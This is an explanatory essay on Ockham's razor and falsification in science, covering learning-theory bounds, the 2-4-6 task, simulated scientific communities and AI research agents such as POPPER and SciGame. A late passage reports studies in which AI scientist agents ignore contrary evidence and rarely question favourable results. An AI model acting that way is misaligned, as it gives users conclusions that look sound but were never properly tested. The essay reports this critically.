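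A preference for short rules makes a good fit more credible mainly because there are few short rules, not because they are short. There are fewer than 2,048 strings of 10 bits or fewer, which limits how many short rules could pass a test by luck. Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, traces this point to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who showed in 1978 that restricting attention to simple hypotheses makes a good fit more credible. Pearl added that simplicity was "only incidental to the analysis". Any other set with as many hypotheses would have given the same result, however complicated they were. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann later proved a parallel result for an "Anti-Occam" procedure that picks from small sets of complicated rules.

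The guarantee holds only if the player fixes the code before seeing the answers. Someone who waits could invent a code in which their favourite rule is one bit long, and then report a guaranteed error rate of 2.3%. That guarantee would be as worthless as the hottest of 20 sets of readings from the cooling water. This defence of simplicity therefore accounts for the rules people could have chosen, and a short description in a code fixed beforehand shows that there weren't many.

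### Bayes' rule and flexible hypotheses

Bayesians get a similar effect without building in a preference for simplicity. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and compares two hypotheses that they think equally probable at the start. One is that the coin is fair, and the other is that it has an unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the bias is unknown, each number of heads from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1/11. If the coin is fair, numbers near 5 are much more probable than the others.

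| Heads in 10 tosses | Probability if fair | Probability if bias unknown | Odds after the tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 9.1% | 2.7 to 1 for fair |
| 7 | 11.7% | 9.1% | 1.3 to 1 for fair |
| 8 | 4.4% | 9.1% | 2.1 to 1 for unknown bias |
| 9 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 9.3 to 1 for unknown bias |

Surprisingly, the fair coin is still ahead after seven heads, although a bias of 0.7 would make that result 26.7% probable. The unknown-bias hypothesis always fits at least as well as the fair coin once someone has picked the best value for the bias, but the rule also takes into account all the other values the hypothesis allowed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains that a flexible model has to spread its probability over many possible observations, which leaves less for the one that occurred.

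A hypothesis is simple in this sense if it tightly constrains which results to expect. Bayes' rule doesn't reward a model for having few parts, or favour fair coins. The hypothesis "this coin lands heads 90% of the time" is just as definite as "this coin is fair", and it would fit nine heads far better than either of the other hypotheses.

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike reached a similar trade-off without Bayes' rule. He estimated how well a model will predict new data by taking the logarithm of the highest probability the model can give the observed data and subtracting the number of adjustable parameters. For these ten tosses, the fair coin also scores higher on his formula if seven land heads, and the unknown bias scores higher if eight do.

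In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys proposed giving simpler equations higher probabilities before seeing any data. Popper objected that simpler theories are often less probable. If a straight line counts as a kind of parabola, "it is a parabola" can't be less probable than "it is a straight line". Bayesians can avoid this by comparing the straight line only with parabolas that curve. Popper's argument then no longer applies, and only knowledge of the subject can settle which is more probable.

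That knowledge can outweigh the preference for simplicity. Someone who found the coin in a conjuror's pocket might start with odds of 100 to 1 in favour of a bias, and five heads in ten tosses would lower those odds only to about 37 to 1. *It's all in your head* (2026), which reviews Bayesian accounts of Ockham's razor, quotes a warning that Bayes' theorem will sometimes contradict Ockham because it takes further circumstances into account.

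### Fewer changes of mind

Kevin Kelly, a philosopher who works on formal learning theory, defends simplicity as a way to find the truth without unnecessary changes of mind. Suppose an astronomer wants to know how many moons a planet has. Better telescopes will eventually reveal all of them, but each may take any length of time to appear. The simplest policy is to believe that the planet has only the moons seen so far. If there are three, the astronomer will change their mind three times, once as each moon appears.

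Suppose another astronomer guesses one more moon than anyone has seen, and so starts by guessing one. If none turns up, they must eventually switch to zero, because otherwise they would be wrong forever about a planet with no moons. If a moon then appears, they have to change their mind a second time, whereas the astronomer with the simple policy changes only once. No policy does better than the simple one in the worst case.

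Sterkenburg (2026), in a sequel also called *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, quotes Kelly's phrase for this, "the straightest possible path to the truth". The preference for simplicity doesn't require the truth to be simple, and it works even if the planet has fifty moons. But it doesn't make the current guess likely to be right. Someone who knows that giant planets usually have dozens of moons would do better on average by guessing high.

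Kelly objects that the statistical defences of the razor concern "passive prediction", while the razor should help us choose the true theory. They also depend on random errors in the data, and he expects simplicity to matter even without them. The astronomer's case has no such errors, and the simple policy still has an advantage. This makes Kelly's argument the best support for simplicity as advice about what to believe first, although the advantage is only fewer changes of mind.

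### Green and grue

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a problem for every attempt to say which hypotheses are simple. An object is "grue" if someone examines it before 2100 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. "All emeralds are grue" therefore fits the evidence as well as "all emeralds are green", and it is just as short. But it predicts that any emerald nobody examines before 2100 is blue.

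Goodman argued that whether "green" is simpler than "grue" depends on the language we start with. To us, "green" seems simpler because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But suppose a thing is "bleen" if it is examined before 2100 and is blue, or is not examined before then and is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2100, and otherwise bleen", so to them "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date. Scientists meet milder versions of this problem. For example, the same circle has the equation x² + y² = 1 in Cartesian coordinates and r = 1 in polar coordinates.

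The length bound still holds, because it applies to any language that the player fixes beforehand. But that also means it gives no reason to choose our language. The choice matters less as tests accumulate. If "green" takes 40 more bits to write in the other language, the extra length adds 12 percentage points to the guaranteed error rate with 231 tests, and less than 0.03 points with 100,000 tests.

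Sterkenburg emphasises that the number of data patterns a family of rules can fit doesn't depend on how people write the rules down. But this number can't distinguish "green" from "grue" either, since each allows exactly one pattern.

Formal learning theorists have an answer that doesn't rely on vocabulary. Suppose an inquirer considers "all emeralds are green" and every hypothesis of the form "emeralds are green up to the nth one examined, and blue after that". Someone who believes "all green" until a blue emerald turns up will change their mind at most once. Someone who starts with a particular switching point may have to change twice, first when an emerald after that point is green and again when a later one is blue. Translating everything into "grue" and "bleen" doesn't change these counts. However, the counts depend on considering every switching point. If "green" and one version of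 "grue" are the only two candidates, they are equally good places to start.

Goodman's own answer was that "green" has a record of successful use in predictions and "grue" doesn't. If he was right, the apparent preference for simplicity is partly a preference for ideas that have worked before.

### Where complex models predict better

In their review, Dubova and colleagues conclude that simplicity helps a model to predict only when the simplifying assumptions are roughly right. If most untested drugs do nothing, "no effect" is a good starting assumption for a new drug, but it would be a bad one for the side effects of aspirin, which is known to act on the body in many ways. Climate scientists get better forecasts by combining dozens of models than by choosing one. But Dubova and colleagues also note that there is little evidence that complex models are better than ones with a few important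 variables at predicting which offenders will reoffend or how the lives of children in fragile families will turn out.

Models with too few components can also mislead people about causes. The review cites an analysis of LEGO prices in which sets for older children appeared to cost more, less or the same, depending on whether the model included variables such as the number and weight of the pieces.

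A more surprising phenomenon is double descent, in which adding parameters to a model first improves its predictions, then worsens them as the model starts to fit random errors in the data, and then can improve them again. The traditional view includes only the first two stages. The review illustrates all three with noisy data from a curve of degree three. A straight line fits badly, a curve of degree three predicts well, and one of degree twenty swings wildly between the points. A curve of degree one thousand, which has far more parameters than there are data points, predicts well again.

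This is probably because infinitely many such curves pass through all the points, and the usual fitting procedures tend to produce a smooth one, so the constraint is in the procedure. Dubova and colleagues suggest judging the simplicity of the whole modelling process, not just the model.

This defends simplicity by constraints only in part. Buchholz and Raidl argue that the VC dimension is not informative about neural networks. They cite Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues, who showed in 2017 that standard networks could perfectly fit images with randomly assigned labels, using the same training procedure that gives good predictions when the labels are correct. By Balduzzi's argument, a procedure that can fit any labels has no guarantee of predicting well, so such a guarantee can't explain why the networks predict well on real images.

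In *Cutting-edge science has moved beyond Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg uses AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, to argue that good prediction doesn't require a theory with few components. This seems right. Newton could describe planets with four equations because the details of their atoms don't affect their orbits. A protein's shape, however, depends on many interactions between atoms that all matter at once, and no simple set of laws lets us derive that shape from its chemical sequence.

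However, if someone finishes a model and then tests it on cases that played no part in building it, they are testing one fixed rule, and its length drops out of the bound. A model that passes 231 fresh random tests has an error rate of at most 2%, with 99% confidence, however many parameters it has. Simplicity helps when people have to use the same data to choose a hypothesis and to judge it. People can trust a very complex model if it passes enough new tests, as long as later cases resemble those tests.

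Complex models can also lead to simple ones. In one project that Dubova and colleagues describe, psychologists fitted a complex machine-learning model to about 40 million moral decisions, then used it to improve a simpler theory of moral judgement.

### Is simplicity a sign of truth?

The philosopher Richard Swinburne defends the strongest claim for Ockham's razor. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) quotes his view that, other things being equal, the simplest hypothesis is more likely to be true than any other available one, and that this is an ultimate principle. The paper objects that he leaves "simplicity" as vague as Ockham did. Goodman's problem makes this objection serious, because no one can apply the principle without first choosing a language.

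According to Sober, Newton wrote in an unpublished manuscript that his principles of simplicity were justified because God had created the laws of nature. Without some such reason, it's hard to see why the world should suit our preference for simplicity. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, called Ockham's razor "a very dangerous implement in biology", where evolution has often produced untidy mechanisms.

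The philosopher John Norton thinks that talk of simplicity stands in for particular facts about a subject. He argues that fitting a straight line before a parabola works well if straight lines correspond to stronger or more probable processes in that field. If he is right, the statistical defences are circular, since they help only when people happen to try hypotheses in an order that matches the facts.

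In the sequel, Sterkenburg replies that the preference can be a clever strategy even if nobody knows whether it matches the facts, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Suppose there are 100 families of rules, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, and each includes all the earlier ones. A scientist could search the largest family for the rule that fits best, or use a method that penalizes rules from later families. If the best rule is in the 25th family, the penalty nearly halves the guaranteed margin of error. If it is in the 100th, the margin grows by only about 2%. If the method still chooses a rule from one of the last families, that suggests the ordering was bad.

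This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, but it concerns prediction and requires random cases from a stable source, as Sterkenburg admits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) responds to his earlier paper by calling the razor's wider relevance to decisions "obscure". That criticism is too harsh for someone choosing a rule from limited data, since the guarantees address that problem. It is fairer for a government choosing between two policies, where the people affected may differ from those in the data.

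Sober thinks that some uses of Ockham's razor point to the truth but rest on assumptions about the subject being studied. All living birds have wings, so biologists infer that their common ancestor had them too. The alternative, that wings evolved separately many times, requires more changes. That difference is good evidence for a winged ancestor if such changes are rare, which is an assumption about evolution rather than about simplicity.

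He also separates a "razor of silence" from a "razor of denial". When one cause is enough to explain something, we follow the razor of silence by not asserting a second cause, and the razor of denial by asserting that there isn't one. Only the razor of denial needs simplicity to be a sign of truth. A geologist who found that glaciers were enough to explain the basins of the Great Lakes could reasonably have said nothing about rivers, but one who concluded that rivers had played no part would have been wrong if Chamberlin was right.

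## Whether looking for refutations finds the truth sooner

Popper's advice to attack our own ideas could be good even if a test doesn't have to be an attack. Researchers have checked this by comparing people who look for refutations with people who don't, and they have made the same comparison with simulated scientists and research software. They know the right answer in these studies, or treat one as known, so they can see who finds it and how soon, which isn't possible when scientists are working on an open question.

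### The 2-4-6 task

In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. They had to find the rule by writing down other sets of three numbers, and he told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt very sure of it.

Students had to find a rule, which was "any three numbers in increasing order". A typical student guessed "numbers that go up by two", tried sets that fit this guess, such as 8, 10, 12 and 20, 22, 24, was told each time that they followed the rule, and then announced the wrong rule. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule, though 21 eventually found it.

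To discover the mistake, a student had to try a set that broke their own rule but fitted Wason's, such as 1, 2, 3. Trying 6, 4, 2 didn't help, because it broke both rules. Students could also have discovered the mistake by picking sets at random. Three numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100 are in increasing order about 16% of the time, so ten random sets have about an 83% chance of refuting "numbers that go up by two".

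Wason compared how often students tried sets that conflicted with their current hypothesis and how often they tried sets that agreed with it. Those who tried more conflicting sets found the rule sooner and more often, but they may have done both because they were careful. The example 2, 4, 6 also suggests a rule much narrower than the true one, and, as Klayman and Ha pointed out, this is the case in which trying sets that agree with the hypothesis can't expose the mistake.

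### Telling people to look for refutations

Assigning the strategy is a better way to find out whether it helps. In 1977 Clifford Mynatt, Michael Doherty and Ryan Tweney had students study a computer display in which a moving particle stopped near some shapes and not others. The first displays suggested that triangles stopped it, but the effect depended on a shape's brightness. The researchers told some students that a scientist's job is to confirm hypotheses, others that it is to disprove them, and told the rest only to test them. The instructions made little difference, and most students in each group chose to look at displays that would probably agree with their hypothesis. But those who came across a clear refutation usually gave up the hypothesis.

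The next year the same team gave students a much more complicated world and about ten hours to explore it. Training half of them to consider several hypotheses and look for refutations didn't help, and nobody worked out all the laws. The team came to think that people should look for supporting evidence until they have an idea worth trying to refute.

Tweney and other colleagues returned to the 2-4-6 task in 1980 and found that telling people to look for refutations changed which sets they tried but made them no more likely to find the rule. But in Gorman and Gorman's 1984 study, nearly everyone told to look for refutations found the rule, compared with roughly half of the others.

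The most likely reason for the difference is that Gorman and Gorman didn't tell anyone until the end whether an announced rule was right. In the earlier version, people who announced a wrong guess were told so and could keep trying, so the experimenter did some of the refuting for them. Scientists are in the same position as Gorman and Gorman's students, because nobody tells them whether a published theory is true.

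The instruction also worked less well when people doubted the answers. Michael Gorman later told students that up to a fifth of the answers might be wrong, although none were. Many of them then dismissed refutations as errors, a small example of Duhem's problem. Scientists who suspect their instruments also have a reason to dismiss refutations, and they are sometimes right to do so.

Tweney's team helped people do better on Wason's task without mentioning refutation. They told people that every set of three numbers fitted one of two rules, called DAX and MED, and that 2, 4, 6 was a DAX. (A DAX was any set in increasing order, and a MED was any other set.) About 60% of people then got the rule right at their first announcement, compared with roughly a fifth in Wason's experiment.

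This probably works because people like to look for examples of a rule. Someone who thinks that MED means "numbers that don't go up by two" will naturally try 1, 2, 3 as an example and learn that it is a DAX. A positive test of one rule is a negative test of the other, so the tester only needs to care about two hypotheses and doesn't need to want to refute either. This fits Chamberlin's advice to hold several hypotheses at once better than Popper's advice to attack the one we have.

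Two groups have recently given versions of the task to language models. Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi tested 12 models in *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), using rules about the meanings of words instead of numbers. Models that looked for refutations did consistently better than those that looked for support, though none came close to the best possible performance. When a model failed, its guesses tended to drift away from the true rule or to concern the surface features of words instead of their meanings. The link between looking for refutations and doing better is again a correlation, and the hidden rules may favour negative tests. Jhaveri and colleagues say that their rules are mostly broad, as in Wason's study.

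All these people had a short puzzle with a definite answer, and could easily try as many cases as they liked. In Wason's version, the experimenter also chose an example that would mislead them. Experience of real research doesn't seem to help much. In 1977 Michael Mahoney and Bobby DeMonbreun gave the task to 30 scientists and 15 Protestant ministers, and the scientists did no better. That could mean scientists are poor at looking for refutations, or that the puzzle measures a skill they don't need at work, where other people will test their claims.

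### Simulated scientists

Simulations can test a research strategy over thousands of runs without the boredom or misunderstood instructions that can affect human participants. In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated groups of five or ten scientists studying an artificial world. As one illustration, they describe an unknown species whose height, weight, memory and other traits scientists can measure. Some of these traits are correlated, and the species may contain several kinds of individual.

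Each run went like this:

1. A simulated scientist chooses a value for one of 20 or 100 variables, and the world returns a case with that value. The scientist records all the other variables, or half of them.
2. The scientist's theory is a small neural network, which has to compress each case into three or six numbers and then reconstruct it. The network adjusts to the new data. Its error is the difference between the reconstruction and the case.
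3. The scientists share data or theories with each other, under one of several schemes.
4. The run ends when the group has 300 observations. The researchers then measure the error of the theories on the data that the scientists collected, and on 10,000 new cases from the whole world.

The strategies differed only in how a scientist chose the next observation. All but the random strategy started with ten random observations and then chose one in ten of the later ones at random. The table gives the results of 9,060 runs, adjusted for differences such as group size and the complexity of the world. Each figure is a strategy's average error compared with that of the random strategy, so a minus sign means a better fit.

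| Strategy | Where the scientist looks next | Error on own data | Error on the whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | anywhere | 0 | 0 |
| Novelty | far from all earlier observations | +158 | +262 |
| Falsification and disagreement | near cases that meet both conditions below | −282 | +582 |
| Falsification | near a case that the theory explained badly | −276 | +657 |
| Disagreement | near a case on which two scientists' theories differ | −405 | +667 |
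| Confirmation and disagreement | near a case that the theory explained well and on which theories differ | −431 | +720 |
| Confirmation | near a case that the theory explained well | −433 | +1,228 |

Scientists who chose experiments at random had the most accurate theories, although their theories fitted their own data worse than those from any other strategy except novelty. Scientists who looked for confirmation had the least accurate theories, even though theirs seemed the best. Falsification was clearly less accurate than choosing at random, but it added only about half as much error as confirmation did.

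Dubova and colleagues attribute this to the cases the scientists collected. Scientists who let their theories guide them gathered cases that resembled each other, increasingly so as they went on. Similar cases are easy to explain, so the theories fitted them well. Scientists who sought novelty had the opposite problem, because they gathered odd cases that told them little about typical ones.

Among groups using the same strategy, those with a better fit to their own data still tended to be closer to the truth. But fit was misleading for choosing between strategies. Starting each scientist with 10, 50 or 100 random observations, to represent a good existing theory, didn't change how the strategies ranked.

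### Is that what Popper meant?

"Falsification" in this model means testing again near an earlier failure. A player of the number box who expected "powers of two" but got a yes for 12 would do this by spending the next four turns on 10, 11, 13 and 14. Popper, by contrast, wanted scientists to derive a bold prediction and check it where it was most likely to be wrong, often somewhere nobody has looked. The 1919 eclipse expeditions, for example, didn't go back to an earlier failure of Einstein's theory.

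The simulated theories can't be refuted either. A wrong prediction slightly changes a network's weights but doesn't rule out any hypothesis. The disagreement strategy comes closest to Platt's procedure because it picks cases where two theories make different predictions. But it picks only from cases that somebody has already collected, whereas a scientist following Platt would work out where the theories differ most among all possible cases and test them there.

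The scoring also favours choosing tests at random because it averages the error over typical cases, which is also why the guarantee for surviving hypotheses required random tests. This is fair if the aim is to predict ordinary cases. But scientists often want the law that also holds in the rare cases where rival laws make different predictions. Newton's theory would score almost perfectly on the motion of a random sample of objects, and scientists who measured objects at random would probably never have noticed the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

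Dubova and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Theory-driven experiments might be cheaper or faster, and a group might do well if its members specialised, which the study's scoring doesn't reward. They also doubt that anyone could choose experiments completely at random, since somebody has to decide which variables to measure.

So the model doesn't refute Popper's advice, but it gives good reason to be wary of a common substitute for it. Scientists who think they are testing a theory severely may be repeatedly testing it against one known anomaly, and they may learn little about anything else from the theory's growing success with that anomaly.

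### A community with rival hypotheses

*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) simulates a community with a list of 14 rival statistical models, one of which is true. The models relate an outcome to up to three factors and their interactions. At each step, a scientist proposes a rival to the community's current favourite, the simulation generates 100 new observations, and the model with the better score becomes the favourite. The score, such as Akaike's, measures fit with a penalty for complexity.

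What varies is how scientists choose the rival. "Tess" adds or removes one factor. "Mave" ignores the favourite and picks any model at random. "Bo" adds interactions to the favourite, to find out under what conditions it holds. Bo sounds like the most critical of the three, but communities in which 99% of the scientists were Bos did worst:

| Community | Time spent on the true model, Akaike's score | Time spent on the true model, Schwarz's score |
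|---|---|---|
| Mostly Tess | 47% | 67% |
| Mostly Mave | 41% | 72% |
| Mostly Bo | 25% | 48% |
| Equal mixture | 36% | 62% |

Bo only proposes models more complicated than the current favourite. The community therefore tests its favourite repeatedly, but often against the wrong alternatives, and ends up with models that are too complicated. When the researchers added a scientist who repeats other people's experiments, communities of Bos had almost perfect replication rates even though the true model was seldom their favourite, because the same false model kept beating the same false rival.

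This suggests that the choice of rival matters at least as much as how tough the test is. The equal mixture was never the best at staying on the truth, but it avoided the worst results. However, the community drops a model after one defeat, no matter how many times that model has won, and few scientists would change their minds so quickly.

### Copying what seems to work

Scientists also decide which of their colleagues' theories to build on, and the natural choice is the ones that seem to be doing well. Louis and Dubova (2026), in *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, studied this in 2,301 simulations, each with 20 to 200 scientists and 2,500 experiments in total. The scientists again fitted small neural networks to their data, but they could now specialise in part of the world and were scored only on that part. Those with poor theories copied pieces of other people's. A setting called success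 bias controlled how strongly they preferred theories that seemed successful.

Theories fit the data already collected much better than they matched the truth, and the gap grew as the world became more complex. This happened even in the 268 runs with no copying. Part of the gap is unsurprising, since a theory usually fits the data that shaped it better than new data. The paper also gives one error as an absolute value and the other as a percentage, which makes the size of the gap hard to interpret.

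The effect of copying is clearer, because it shows up in the actual errors alone:

- Success bias improved the worst quarter of theories (a correlation of 0.36).
- It made the best quarter worse (−0.57).
- It hardly affected the average (−0.05), although theories seemed better on average (0.17).

Copying successful theories got rid of bad ideas, but it also led scientists working on the same part of the world to make nearly the same predictions, so they stopped exploring. That might be acceptable in a field that mainly needs to avoid errors, but it would be a problem in one looking for a single very good theory, as astronomers were with Mercury.

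Louis and Dubova then had a program search for the settings that made theories seem most successful. It chose strong success bias and the largest networks available. Its final settings ranked at the 81st percentile of random settings for apparent success but at the 32nd for actual success.

The obvious remedy is to test a theory on data that played no part in building it, but none of these simulated scientists did so. Real scientists do, as when Galle looked for Neptune to check a prediction calculated without data from that part of the sky. The simulation is therefore most relevant to fields where new data are scarce and people judge theories mainly by how well they explain what is already known. Louis and Dubova add that all the scientists in a run had the same habits, and that the simulation's results may have little application where nobody knows the structure of the world.

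### A program that tries to refute

Research software allows a different kind of comparison, because it works on real data and its makers can remove one part to see what it does. Most of these systems use agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a series of steps by itself. *AIGS* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system with a separate "FalsificationAgent", which looked for the factors behind notable results and checked them by removing one at a time. The system's discoveries were not as good as those of experienced researchers.

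A better test is POPPER, named after the philosopher, which Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*. A user gives it a hypothesis such as "the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2", a protein that immune cells use as a signal. It then repeats these steps:

1. A design agent thinks of something that should be true if the gene had no such effect, for example that two quantities are unrelated. It can see what the available data sets contain, but not the data.
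2. A relevance checker, which is another language model, rejects the proposal if it doesn't really follow.
3. An execution agent analyses the data and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the claim of no effect were true.
4. The program turns the p-value into a score of 0.5/√p and multiplies it by the scores so far. If the product reaches 10, POPPER accepts the user's hypothesis. Otherwise it goes on to another test, up to a limit.

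The score works like a fair bet. If there is no effect, the average score is 1, so someone who started with £1 and multiplied it by each score would not expect to gain, and would have at most a one in ten chance of ever reaching £10. The program can therefore stop as soon as the product of its scores reaches 10, or keep adding tests, and still have no more than a 10% risk of accepting a false hypothesis. This doesn't work with ordinary p-values, because someone who keeps testing until p falls below 0.05 will eventually succeed by luck.

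For ZAP70, the first test gave p = 1, for a score of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised the product of the scores to 2.67. The third couldn't run and seems to have counted as another 0.5. The fourth gave p = 0.00047, which brought the product to 30.78, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

Huang and colleagues checked the 10% limit by shuffling the data so that no real relationship remained. On three sets of problems, POPPER accepted 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5% of the hypotheses about shuffled data, and 64%, 58% and 59% of the real ones. Without the relevance checker, false acceptances rose to 13%, 34% and 30%. Nine computational biologists who tried one set of problems had similar success rates, but POPPER was almost ten times as fast. With nine people, the comparison could have missed a fairly large difference in success rates.

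This is good evidence that agents need strict statistics and a check that each test bears on the question. It isn't evidence for Popper's advice, because POPPER tries to refute the claim that there is no effect. Its refutations support the user's hypothesis, as Bem's did in his work on extrasensory perception. At worst, POPPER runs out of tests without accepting the hypothesis.

A real attempt to refute the ZAP70 hypothesis would look for other explanations of the results. The second test checked whether the gene's activity rose and fell with that of interleukin-2 genes across different tissues. It might do so only because both are more active in immune tissue, so refuting "no correlation" wouldn't refute "no regulation". The shuffled data couldn't expose this problem, because shuffling removes that kind of correlation too. The relevance checker should catch it, but Huang and colleagues found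 that it was more lenient than people, passing 85% of a sample of proposed tests compared with 77% for human judges.

### A critic who runs no experiments

*HypoForge* (Qian, Lei and colleagues, 2026) separates proposer and critic more clearly, using a design modelled on generative adversarial networks. One agent proposes a batch of hypotheses, and another scores them on seven criteria, such as whether they are falsifiable and whether the proposed cause is plausible. A third turns the criticism into written advice for the next round.

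With the critic's feedback, the program found 65% of the hypotheses on a reference list for problems it hadn't seen before, compared with 49% without the feedback. The 65% is an average of three runs that varied a lot. The program's average quality score also rose from 0.73 to 0.79, but that is weaker evidence because the critic that assigns the scores also advises the proposer.

The critic comments on hypotheses but doesn't test them, so this is evidence that criticism helps people or programs propose better hypotheses. The critic's work is closer to that of Dutilh Novaes's Skeptic than to an experiment.

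Qian and colleagues also compared how well programs test hypotheses. HypoForge's experiments supported 66% of a set of hypotheses, compared with 42% for POPPER. But the set contained only hypotheses that the researchers took to be true, so a program that accepted everything would have scored 100%, and POPPER's safeguards against accepting false hypotheses could only lower its score.

### Choosing one's own experiments

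In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared agents that choose their own experiments with agents that receive a ready-made set of observations. They gave nine language models 44 scientific laws to find, 20 of them classical and 24 from papers published between April and September 2026. Each law also had an altered version, for example with a different exponent, so that a model couldn't succeed by remembering the answer.

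Before each experiment, an agent had to state at least two hypotheses, its confidence in each, and the result it expected under each. This is very close to what Chamberlin and Platt recommended. Whether it helped depended on the model. Here is how well three models found the altered versions of the recent laws, scored on predictions about new cases, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Score with four ready-made observations | Score with its own experiments |
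|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 0.15 | not given separately here |

Qwen3.7 Plus made 5 exact discoveries in 72 attempts whether or not it chose its own experiments. Terra fell from 6 to 1 when it chose its own, while GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, rose from 7 to 12. These numbers are small, and the models that chose their own experiments could also ask for more than four observations, so part of Sol's and Astra's improvement may come from having more data.

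Zhao and colleagues measured how often models found an altered law to within a set tolerance after eight observations. Three models succeeded in 47% to 65% of attempts with the ready-made sets, and in 28% to 35% with their own experiments. But when the models received a formula that covered both the original and the altered law, and only had to find out which one applied, GPT-6 Astra succeeded more than 95% of the time after a single experiment.

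So choosing a test that separates rival hypotheses worked extremely well once the agent had the rivals, and much less well while it was still looking for them. This agrees with the arithmetic of elimination, in which chosen questions find the truth quickly only if it is among the listed hypotheses. It also fits the Tweney team's suggestion that refutation is more useful late in an inquiry than early. But SciGame has no version in which agents state only one hypothesis, so it can't show whether having to state two made a difference. Unlike laboratories, its worlds also have no measurement error.

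### Agents that ignore refutations

A component that produces refutations is useful only if its refutations change something. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that current agents don't reliably question favorable results. They say a good scientist asks what the evidence for any result would look like if the hypothesis were wrong. For example, someone who calculates that a new battery material will conduct well should check whether the simulation's assumptions produced that answer before trying to make the material.

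Their main evidence comes from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), a study of more than 25,000 runs by agents in eight fields. The agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs, and revised a belief because of a refutation in only 26% of cases. The choice of language model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance in success, and the surrounding software for 1.5%. If these results hold generally, adding a critic to a model that doesn't respond to criticism will achieve little. The two papers share two authors, so they are not independent, and the figures describe models from early 2026 or before.

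*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that programmers can run software against strong tests at every step, but in much of science only a new experiment can expose a mistake. AI agents that analyse existing data faster will therefore produce more positive results that look plausible, and the paper recommends experiments designed to challenge each hypothesis. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that publishing an agent's code and results doesn't show that its design could ever have refuted the hypothesis. Both points apply equally to human researchers, who also publish analyses that had little chance of refuting their hypotheses.

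Bisht and colleagues accept that individual scientists are biased too, citing Wason, but think agents should be compared with the whole scientific community, in which other people try to replicate and criticise a result. They doubt that a community of agents would provide the same correction, because the agents are too similar. When they asked 12 models from four companies for new hypotheses based on published papers, answers from different companies' models were nearly as similar as repeated answers from one model (0.64 against 0.72 for papers on materials, on a scale where 1 is identical). Ten hypotheses from ten different models amounted to about 3.6 distinct ideas, compared with 2.9 for ten from a single model. A critic that shares most of the proposer's assumptions is unlikely to question them, which was Longino's worry about human communities.

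## Whether rivals should test each other

The simulated scientists had no careers to protect, but a real proposer may care more about passing a test than about being right, and a tester may badly want the theory to fail. Economists have worked out how much a test can reveal about a proposer who only wants to pass. Psychologists and neuroscientists have tried having rivals work on the same experiment.

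### An expert who only wants to pass

Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, imagine a tester, Alice, who wants to know what process produces a series of results, such as rainy and dry days. Bob says he knows. Before any results come in, he must give her a theory that gives the probability of every possible series. Alice announces beforehand how she will test it. She doesn't want to reject a correct theory, so she chooses a test that such a theory will pass at least, say, 95% of the time.

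Suppose Bob knows nothing about the process. Whichever theory he announces, some series of results would make him fail. But he can pick his theory at random, with odds suited to the test. Olszewski and Sandroni proved that, whatever test Alice uses, this can give him an almost 95% chance of passing up to any date he chooses, however the results turn out.

A single draw from an urn with balls of 20 colours shows how this can happen. Alice asks Bob how probable each colour is, then draws a ball and rejects his theory if it is the colour he called least likely. The least likely of 20 colours has a probability of at most 1/20, so the true theory passes at least 95% of the time. If Bob knows nothing, he can pick a colour at random and call it the least likely, and he then has a 1 in 20 chance of failing whatever colour Alice draws.

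The general proof treats the test as a game in which Nature chooses the process, Bob chooses a theory, and Bob's score is his chance of passing.

1. Suppose Nature goes first and Bob sees its choice. He announces the true process, and passes at least 95% of the time because the test rarely rejects the truth.
2. Nature could instead choose between several processes at random. If Bob knows the odds, he can average the processes into one theory. That theory is correct about what he should expect to see, so he still passes at least 95% of the time.
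3. Nature therefore has no strategy, random or not, that would keep Bob below 95% if he knew it.
4. The minimax theorem says that, in games like this, a player who could reach a certain score by knowing the opponent's strategy can get almost the same score without knowing it, by choosing at random with the right odds.
5. So some way of choosing theories at random gives Bob a chance of almost 95% against every process.

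The proof shows that the right odds exist, but not how to find them. It also needs a fixed number of results. Some tests would eventually catch Bob if Alice could collect results for ever, but he can delay being caught past any date he chooses.

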